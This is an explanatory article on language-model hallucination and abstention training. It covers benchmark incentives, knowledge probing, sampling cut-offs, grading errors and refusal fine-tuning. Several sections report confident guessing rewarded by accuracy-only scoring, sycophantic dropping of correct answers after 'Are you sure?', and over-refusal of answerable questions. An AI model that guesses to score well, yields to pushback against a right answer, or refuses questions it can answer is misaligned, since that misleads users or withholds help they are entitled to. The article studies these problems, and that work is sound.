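# Teaching language models to say "I don't know": questioning, abstention training and web search

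## Why language models answer questions they cannot answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now ask them factual questions they would once have typed into a search engine. The answers are often right, but the wrong ones are usually written just as fluently and confidently. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination.

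In a small example from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. Each chatbot gave a different wrong expansion, and none asked for context or declined to answer.

Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Ideally, a model would abstain when its answer would probably be wrong and answer otherwise. In practice, models tend to answer, or state confidence, more often than their accuracy warrants. The way developers train and test models explains much of this overconfidence.

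### Three stages of training

Developers typically build a chatbot in three stages, as OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy explained in his general-audience lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025). In the first stage, pretraining, they collect an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. They then adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually comes next in the text. One such public dataset, FineWeb, contains about 15 trillion tokens. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

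Most of the text a language model imitates is written with confidence. An obituary gives a date of birth, and hardly anyone publishes a page to say that they don't know one. False statements in the training text also cause some errors, but they cannot explain all of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its training data were true and many of them were abstentions.

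Their proof ties writing to judging. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model itself to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. A model that sorts badly must also write badly, because

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that look plausible. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their share of the training text. Both corrections are usually small. Any birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

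A model makes more errors when correct answers are harder to tell from incorrect ones. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells a word, but birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Facts that appear once serve as a statistical stand-in for those that never appear. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely.

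None of this means that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), lecture notes from a class that Kalai taught at MIT, works through the extreme case of a model that only outputs "I don't know", which makes no errors and has a δ close to 1. Later training can give up this kind of calibration, so the large amount of guessing that remains afterwards needs another explanation.

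The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on example conversations with good replies. The model learns from these what an assistant's answer looks like. Karpathy gives the example of training conversations that ask who Tom Cruise is or who Genghis Khan was. Whoever wrote the replies either knew the answer or looked it up, so every reply is correct and confident. When a user then asks about Orson Kovats, a name Karpathy made up, the model follows the same pattern and writes a short biography. On three tries, Falcon 7B, an older open model, described Kovats as a science fiction writer, a character in a 1950s television show and a former minor league baseball player.

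Experiments support much of this account. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the replies attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data, so changing those replies changes how the model responds to such questions. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, took 3,468 example conversations and removed the claims that the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could not consistently recall. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on the trimmed conversations raised the model's refusals from 2 to 55 on 500 prompts about real-world entities, and from 4 to 252 on 500 requests for a biography.

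The remaining answers were also more accurate. On biographies, the share of claims supported by the evidence rose from 36% to 56%, though the number of supported claims fell by about half. The trimming step could replace a reply with a refusal when too little of it was left, so some of the new caution may come from examples of refusing, and not only from the absence of unfamiliar facts.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it hallucinate more. According to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and hallucination rises linearly as they learn them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause, counting only wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly before as hallucinations. Accuracy on those questions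 peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the training data contained no new facts, accuracy stayed level.

New facts about invented but realistic names caused forgetting, while facts about random strings of characters caused almost none, even when there were a million of them. If the examples had merely taught a habit of answering, both kinds of facts should have done the same harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference between similar stored facts is a main cause of the forgetting. This is good evidence about facts a model once stored and then lost, but the model never had any facts about Orson Kovats. Imitation still seems the better explanation for why models answer questions like the one about him.

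The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. People cannot check every claim, and they may well like answers that sound confident. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) warns that this kind of training may put coherence and confidence ahead of factuality. The training has helped in other ways, such as making models less likely to repeat common misconceptions.

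When a question has a checkable answer, developers can reward a model directly for getting it right. Chris Hay, an engineer speaking on an IBM podcast, summed up the usual scheme as "You got this right, have a cookie". If "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer, the model loses nothing by guessing. Developers can also reward abstention, but this has complications, which a later section covers.

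### Tests that give "I don't know" a zero

The second half of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is about benchmarks. Developers compare versions of a model by their scores on standard benchmarks, which influence which data and methods they keep. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

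A language model scored only on correct answers is like a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong ones. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and a blank answer earns nothing, so abstaining is never the best choice, even when the guess is unlikely to be right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models of that year, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. SimpleQA counts questions that a model does not attempt separately from the ones it gets wrong (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). The first three rows below give each model's results per 100 questions, and the other three are calculated from them.

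| SimpleQA, 2025 figures | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Risk | 54% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate | 26% | 75% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points. It also gave nearly three times as many false answers.

This comparison illustrates a real incentive very well, but it is weaker evidence that benchmarks cause hallucination, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also produced the more cautious model when accuracy benchmarks already dominated the leaderboards, so developers can evidently resist the incentive.

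### Coverage, risk and hallucination rate

In the lower half of the table, coverage is the share of all questions that a model answers. The small GPT-5 model answered 48 out of 100 questions, so its coverage was 48%. Risk is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, in this case 26 of 48, or 54%. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, in this case 26 of 100.

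The hallucination rate equals coverage times risk. A model can lower it by answering fewer questions, by being right more often when it answers, or both. Between o4-mini and the GPT-5 model, coverage fell by half and risk by less than a third, so most of the drop in the hallucination rate came from answering fewer questions.

These numbers do not measure over-refusal, which means abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. Measuring it requires making the model answer anyway, as Kalai and colleagues did in a 2026 paper. In their own run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. When instructed to make a best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on only 1.5%. Its share of right answers was then slightly higher than that of o4-mini under the same instruction.

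Answering roughly 62 more questions out of every 100 thus added about 6 correct answers and 56 false ones. By this rough measure, fewer than one in ten of those abstentions had prevented a correct answer.

### When answering pays

Whether it is worth giving up 6 correct answers to avoid 56 false ones depends on how bad a false answer is. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, then giving it earns on average

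*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, that is, when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, *t*. With no penalty (*L* = 0) the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making. With *L* = 1 it is 0.5, and with *L* = 9 it is 0.9. Going the other way, *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so a threshold of 0.75 calls for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at this point, which is a slip; the 2026 version has 3.)

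The extra guesses by GPT-5-mini were right a little over 9% of the time, so on average they would have raised its score only if each wrong answer lost less than about a tenth of a point. The ranking in OpenAI's comparison reverses at an even smaller penalty. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, the cautious model scores 22 − 26*L* per 100 questions and the other model scores 24 − 75*L*, so the cautious model leads when *L* exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04.

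Other papers write the same rule with different numbers. One common version gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average gain from answering is then

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*,

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. These are the earlier scores multiplied by 1 − *t*. Kalai and colleagues also use a version with 1 for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, and subtracting *t* from each of those gives 1 − *t*, 0 and −*t*. The units change from one version to the next, but the best decision on any given question does not.

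They mainly propose printing the scoring rule in the question, a format they call an open rubric, in the benchmarks that developers already care about. In February 2026 they tried it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They paired each model with a simple safeguard in which the model generates two answers and abstains if it judges them inconsistent.

When the question did not state a scoring rule, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models (for Gemini 3 Pro, from 71% to 61%), so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, it picked the better of the two answers instead.

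According to the paper, real users rarely say how much harm an error would do them. The harm also varies a good deal, since a made-up acronym matters less than a wrong figure for how many people an elevator can carry. Giving a model a threshold is also of little use if the model misjudges its own chance of being right. In the same experiment, the prompt included the rule, but all four models without the safeguard still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

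### Two remedies

In the 2025 lecture, Karpathy described two ways to deal with the problem. The first is to find out what a model does not know and train it to say so. A language model writes factual questions and answers from a passage of text. The developers put each question to the model under study three or five times, and another model compares its replies with the correct answer. If the replies are consistently wrong, the developers add the question to the training data with "I'm sorry, I don't know" as the right response. Karpathy took the outline from Meta's work on its Llama 3 models.

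The refusals have to match the gaps in that one model's knowledge, so the questioning comes first. A modest number of examples is enough, and Karpathy guesses this is because the network already has some internal signal of uncertainty that ordinary fine-tuning never connects to the words "I don't know".

Karpathy speaks of "interrogating" the model, which popular retellings of *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* turned into "interrogation testing". Researchers call it knowledge probing, the term used in the Llama 3 paper, which AI Singapore's *Unraveling Large Language Model Hallucinations* quotes. Some retellings also say that researchers challenge the model with tough questions, which is a little misleading because the method works with ordinary questions about ordinary documents.

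The second remedy is to let the model look the answer up. Karpathy compares the knowledge in a model's weights to a vague memory of something one read a month ago, and the text in its input to working memory. With web search, the model writes a query between special markers. The software around it then pauses the writing, runs the search and adds the text of the results to the model's input, where the model can draw on it directly. Karpathy prefers this to the first remedy because the user gets an answer. But Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails to turn up a confident answer, a test that gives "I don't know" a zero still rewards guessing.

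## Questioning a model to find what it does not know

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes the procedure that Karpathy summarised. The team held that training after pretraining should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. It therefore drew its questions from text the model had already seen in pretraining, to find out which answers the model could still produce.

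### Meta's six steps

Here is the procedure with an invented example.

1. Take a snippet of pretraining text. Suppose it reads: "Oswin Tarrant designed the lighthouse at Harrow Point and later built the town's pier."
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the snippet: "Who designed the lighthouse at Harrow Point?"
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 to the question alone. Suppose that three of five answers name Robert Stevenson, one names Thomas Stevenson and one names James Douglass. All three were real lighthouse engineers, so these are plausible guesses.
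4. Have Llama 3 grade each answer against the snippet. All five are wrong.
5. Have Llama 3 grade how informative each answer is. All five name a particular person, so they all count as informative. "A nineteenth-century engineer" would not.
6. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know who designed the lighthouse at Harrow Point."

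If most of the answers had named Tarrant, the question would not have needed a refusal. The paper does not give the number of samples or define "consistently" exactly.

The question and the answer key both come from the snippet, so nobody has to write or check anything by hand. It is also reasonable for Llama 3 to grade its own answers, because it only has to compare "Robert Stevenson" with a sentence about Oswin Tarrant. A model grading from memory might well approve its own mistake.

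Meta's team did not explain the informativeness grade, but it is probably there to separate vague replies from the specific false claims the procedure is meant to catch. A vague reply can fail to match the snippet without stating anything false.

An answer key taken from web text will sometimes be wrong. Meta therefore added a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where contradictory or incorrect statements are common.

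### How many times to ask

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. One wrong answer may be bad luck and one right answer may be a lucky guess. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, it fails all of *n* independent samples with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time gets all 10 samples wrong with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The table gives this probability for other cases, including the three or five samples in Karpathy's account.

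| Chance of a right answer | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The last column matches a rule that Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as outside the model's knowledge only if none was correct. They used these labels mainly to fine-tune models for comparison with their reinforcement learning method.

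The meaning of "wrong every time" therefore depends heavily on the number of samples. If a model answers a question correctly about 21% of the time, three samples give it an even chance of being labelled "unknown". With ten samples, the chance is even when the model is right about 7% of the time, and with 256 samples, about 0.3% of the time.

Wei and colleagues give one point for a right answer and subtract one for a wrong answer, so answering gains points on average only when the model's chance of being right is above 0.5. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time loses an average of 0.8 points by answering it, yet their rule almost always classifies that question as "known".

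The rule also accepts lucky guesses. A model that picked a birthday at random 256 times would have about a 50% chance of picking the right date at least once. This cut-off is far too generous for deciding when the model should answer today, but a generous cut-off can still make sense if the developer plans to train the model on the correct answer and hopes to strengthen a weak memory.

A stricter option is to require a majority of correct answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, sampled eight answers per question and required more than half of the gradable ones to be right. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time almost never passes this test. But eight samples give only a rough estimate when the model's accuracy is near 50%, so a model that is right 60% of the time still fails about 41% of the time.

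The *p* in the formula depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.9, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. If the right answer begins with a token outside that group, it will never appear, however many samples one takes. Calderon and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Developers should ideally probe the model with the settings that users will get.

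### Arguing with the model

In this method, asking repeatedly means putting the same question to the model several times without showing it its earlier answers or disputing them. Recent experiments suggest that pushing back with "Are you sure?" measures something other than gaps in the model's knowledge.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run from the same first answer, with "You are wrong!" The table shows how many answers were right at first and after each reply. The brackets show how many right answers were lost and how many wrong ones were corrected.

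| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72 lost, 6 fixed) | 114 (30 lost, 11 fixed) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9 lost, 10 fixed) | 49 (93 lost, 11 fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2 lost, 7 fixed) | 166 (14 lost, 11 fixed) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (6 lost, 12 fixed) | 77 (14 lost, 18 fixed) |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when asked a mild question and far fewer when flatly contradicted, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. The wording of a follow-up does not change what a model knows, so most of these changes must come from how each model responds to doubt. Labs have since released newer models, which may behave differently. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared eleven differently worded challenges and found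 that more aggressive ones made a model more likely to give in.

Short factual questions are closer to what Meta's procedure asks. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, and the model first got 119 right. When told "I think that's wrong", it dropped 71 of its right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. It corrected none when asked to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. When the challenge included the correct answer, the model corrected 65 of its errors, but when the user simply stated a wrong answer, it dropped 77 of its right ones.

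Tran also started a fresh chat for the 81 questions the model had got wrong twice, but this corrected none of its answers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Tran's experiments generally used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so asking the same question again was unlikely to produce a different answer.

Pushback does help some models in some settings. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models on their answers to multiple-choice questions and varied how long their replies could be. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and its overall accuracy fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

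Lee gives a simple rule for the net effect. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive when *a* < *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, *c* was 43% and *k* was 14%, so pushback helps as long as initial accuracy is below 76%, and it was 66%. The same sum for Tran's empty challenge puts the break-even point at about 20%, against an accuracy of 60%. For GPT-5.2 and "Are you sure?" it is about 14%, against 67%.

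Lee's questions also listed the right answer among four options, so reconsidering them mostly required reasoning. A model that can't recall who designed a lighthouse has less information to reason from.

Pushback gives some information about uncertainty, since the models in Lee's experiments were more likely to abandon answers to which they had given a low probability. But even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers that it had given with at least 90% confidence. A developer who labeled every abandoned answer "I don't know" would therefore mislabel many facts that the model knows.

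Inviting the model to abstain works a little better, though it has a similar problem. Tran continued the chat and told Qwen2.5-7B to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident. The model abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice and on 62% of those it had got right twice.

### Bad questions and bad grades

Even with well-chosen samples, some labels will be wrong. One cause is questions that make little sense without their source text. For example, "Who designed the lighthouse?" has a clear answer only next to a snippet about Harrow Point. To build their test set from Wikipedia, Calderon and colleagues started with 5,000 candidate facts and used a model with web search to remove any fact that had even one ambiguous question, which left about 2,200. That filter was strict, but a pipeline without such a filter will probably produce many refusals to questions that nobody could have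 answered.

Graders also make mistakes. The simplest ones compare text. Tran's main grader accepted any answer that contained the reference answer as whole words, so it marked "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" as correct when the right answer was Edward Hopper. This mattered most for Mistral-7B, which tends to write long answers. In one test, Tran showed the model a note containing the right answer to each of 139 questions it had repeatedly got wrong. The text grader marked 71% of the new answers as correct, while a language model that read the full answers marked 25% as correct.

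Text graders also reject correct answers. In Tran's set-up, Llama-3-8B kept generating stray text directly after its reply, so the grader missed correct answers that were joined to that text. Removing the extra text changed between 9% and 19% of the labels for the model's second replies.

When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a poorer, rule-based one during reinforcement learning, the model ended up abstaining on the vast majority of questions. It answered 3.6% of them wrongly and scored −3.6 on a scale that subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right, so it gave essentially no right answers.

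Language models are usually better graders because they can recognise the same answer in different words. Calderon and colleagues compared graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and found that they agreed 98.2% of the time. However, two models can make the same mistakes, so agreement does not prove accuracy. Tran's language-model judge failed to reach the standard Tran had set in advance. Human graders are imperfect too. Two of them agreed on 253 of 272 answers, even after Tran had set the unclear cases aside. A later section covers how often automatic graders err.

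The cut-off determines which grading errors do the most damage. If a question counts as unknown only when none of 256 answers is correct, a single wrong answer graded as correct is enough to mark the question as known. If a grader accepted each wrong answer with a probability of only 1%, independently, it would mark 92% of the questions that the model always gets wrong as known. In practice the figure would be lower, because the same wrong answer comes up many times and a grader tends to repeat its mistakes. With three or five samples, wrongly rejected answers matter more, since a few of them can lead to a refusal on a question the model can answer.

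### The same wrong answer every time

One version of the method takes less work because it needs no answer key. It samples several answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the model doesn't know. This would work in the lighthouse example, where the five answers named three different engineers. If all five had named Robert Stevenson, the model would have appeared confident.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this second kind. They called a model's top answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As models grow, agreement checks will therefore probably miss a larger share of their errors.

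The same study measured how well a standard agreement check separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The check scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, depending on the model and dataset, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

Meta's procedure catches most such errors because it compares each answer with the snippet. It fails when the snippet contains the same mistake. If a popular misconception appears throughout the pretraining data, the model repeats it, the answer key contains it too, and the grader marks the answer correct.

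Asking a different model can help detect self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6%. Disagreement from a second model is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which model is right, and it may be less useful between models that learned from much the same text.

### Asking in another way

Developers can also check a label by asking about the same fact differently, though just rephrasing the question seems to add little. Calderon and colleagues wrote two versions of each question, one close to the wording of the source and one more natural. They ran 104 statistical tests across 13 models and found no significant difference in performance between the versions. These tests compare whole sets of questions, so a second wording may still expose an individual badly written question.

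Cross-examination, or asking related questions whose answers should fit together, reveals more. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model may be able to say that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Of the facts that GPT-5 had stored, by the study's definition, it could answer questions about 83% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it.

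This disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. The reversed questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could often recognise an answer that they could not produce. A model's refusal to answer the question about the Boardwalk would then be a poor guide to what it should say about Oasis.

A more open-ended check is to ask a model for everything it knows about a subject. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained small models on the diaries of invented people and then asked for all of one person's entries. Smaller models tended to produce a random number of entries, either leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Models with enough size and training data learned to recall the right number. But they had practised on many examples of the same task, so the result is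 weak evidence about whether an ordinary chatbot can list the limits of its knowledge.

### Facts a model holds but cannot recall

The most awkward wrong labels come from facts that the model has stored but doesn't produce when asked. In Google's study of how common this is, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten tasks for each. They ran 13 models with and without thinking (writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer) and graded about 4.5 million replies.

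Two of the ten tasks tested whether the model had stored the fact, which the study calls encoding. In both, the model received the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. It had to continue the text in one task and answer a direct question in the other. A model passed if, without thinking, it was right more than half the time on either task. Four more tasks tested whether it could recall the fact from a question alone, with two wordings in each direction. To pass these, it had to be right more than half the time on all four. The remaining four tasks were multiple-choice versions.

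GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. Google's smaller Gemma 3 models lacked many more facts. The share neither encoded nor recalled fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest.

Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 85% of the popular ones.

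Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every task. With eight samples, and if the results are independent, it has about an 84% chance of passing at least one of the two encoding tasks but only a 12% chance of passing all four recall tasks. A model could therefore seem to have stored a fact it can't recall when it is equally unreliable on every task. The authors report that their findings hold for other cut-offs, but at any cut-off a model still has to pass only one encoding task and all four recall tasks. The opening text may also narrow down the possible answers, although the authors tried to exclude facts that a model could guess.

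The results with thinking are harder to dismiss. In models built to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The authors conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. Thinking may also just raise the share of correct answers from slightly under half to slightly over half, but in either case the model could have given a correct answer to a question it had failed.

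If developers question a model with thinking turned off, they will label some facts "I don't know" that the model could have recalled with a little thinking. Training on those labels may teach the model to refuse questions it could answer. Obscure facts are the most likely to be mislabelled this way, and a procedure like Meta's is also likely to write the most refusals for them.

The share of wrong labels is probably well below 26% to 34%, because a fact could fail Google's test for reasons that would not lead to a refusal. For example, the model might have answered correctly four times out of eight, or failed only on a reversed question. Few such questions would become refusals under the rule that all 256 answers must be wrong, but many more would under a majority cut-off.

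"I don't know" can be the right label even for a fact that the model has stored. A user who asks for a quick answer gains nothing from a fact that the model can't produce, and a false answer does the same harm whatever the cause. It makes more sense to label a particular question asked under particular conditions than to label the fact itself. If users will get a model that thinks before it answers, developers should question it with thinking turned on.

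This takes more computation, and it remains unclear exactly when a model should invoke thinking, according to *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary that Google published in August (Calderon and Yona, 2026). The labels also go out of date as training changes the model. Wei and colleagues found that adding their fixed labels to their best reinforcement learning method made its results slightly worse, which they attribute to the labels no longer matching what the model knew. Running Google's full set of tests on a frontier model costs about $500, so developers could afford to repeat a similar check on a sample of their questions during training.

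## Training on examples that say "I don't know"

Once developers know which questions a model gets wrong, they can turn the results into training data. They keep the answers to questions the model can answer and pair the other questions with a refusal. Here are two sample records, one for the invented lighthouse at Harrow Point.

| Question | Sampled answers | Label | Response in the training data |
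|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the first president of the United States? | 5 of 5 right | Known | George Washington was the first president of the United States. |
| Who designed the lighthouse at Harrow Point? | 0 of 5 right | Unknown | I'm sorry, I don't know who designed the lighthouse at Harrow Point. |

The two middle columns help the developers choose the response, but the model trains only on the question and the response. The training itself is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a response of *T* tokens, it adjusts the weights to reduce

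loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log P(token *i* | question and earlier tokens),

which makes each token of the response more likely to follow the question.

The second record leaves out Oswin Tarrant's name because the developers want to teach the model to decline other questions it can't answer, including ones that appear in no record, rather than teach it that fact. The wording of a question rarely shows whether the model can answer it, so the model has to link the refusal to some internal sign that it doesn't know.

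Kang and colleagues tested whether models make that link. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. To measure how unfamiliar each question was, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. When they trained the model on the correct answer to every question, it made more mistakes as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random training questions, how often the model said "I don't know" was unrelated to how familiar the test questions were.

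They argue that a model can't reduce its loss on an unfamiliar question by recalling the answer, but it can still learn which responses are common for such questions. It then gives those responses to other unfamiliar questions. They also showed this with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model tended towards B and C whatever the right answer was.

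Meta used its own data in this way for Llama 3, but the factuality section of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no before-and-after numbers. The measurements come from smaller academic experiments.

### Three early methods

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. In the main version, every training example contains the correct answer, even when the model answered incorrectly. The example then asks "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and ends with "I am sure" if the model's own answer was correct or "I am unsure" if it was not. The model therefore learns to attach a warning to a doubtful answer rather than withhold it.

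They also tested a variant that replaces the answers to unknown questions with one of 16 expressions of uncertainty. Some of these are poor choices. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the trained model replied that it was impossible to know, when it could truthfully have said "I don't know". Le Bas died in Paris, so the reply was itself a small hallucination.

On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the test questions after this training and got 87% of those right. A copy with ordinary fine-tuning answered everything and got 67% right. Out of every 100 questions, the model trained to say "I don't know" gave about 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones, compared with 67 and 33 for the ordinary copy. The training lost roughly one right answer for each wrong one it prevented, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than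 giving a right one.

The main version looked better on questions with no answer, such as how long an invented animal called the Leogoteo lives. LLaMA-13B trained this way refused 96% to 98% of them, depending on the test set, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. But these test sets contain only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling without an answer key. They asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions whose answers varied most as uncertain. In 8 of 12 comparisons, the resulting model was better than the main version at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

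In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. For training, they paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and every other question with a fixed refusal.

The original model answered 37.4% of the test questions correctly when it was simply told to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After fine-tuning, it answered 28.6% correctly and 6.0% wrongly, and refused 65.4%. The main score, which counts both correct answers and refusals of questions labelled unknown, rose from 66.9% to 74.8%. This score overstates the method's success, because a question the model gets right nine times out of ten is labelled unknown, so refusing it counts as a success. Even by this measure,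 the fine-tuned model wrongly refused 19.2% of all the questions.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) also took ten samples per question in *Alignment for Honesty*, but they counted a question as known if even one answer was right. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, Cheng's rule labels the question unknown 99.9% of the time, and Yang's rule labels it known just as often.

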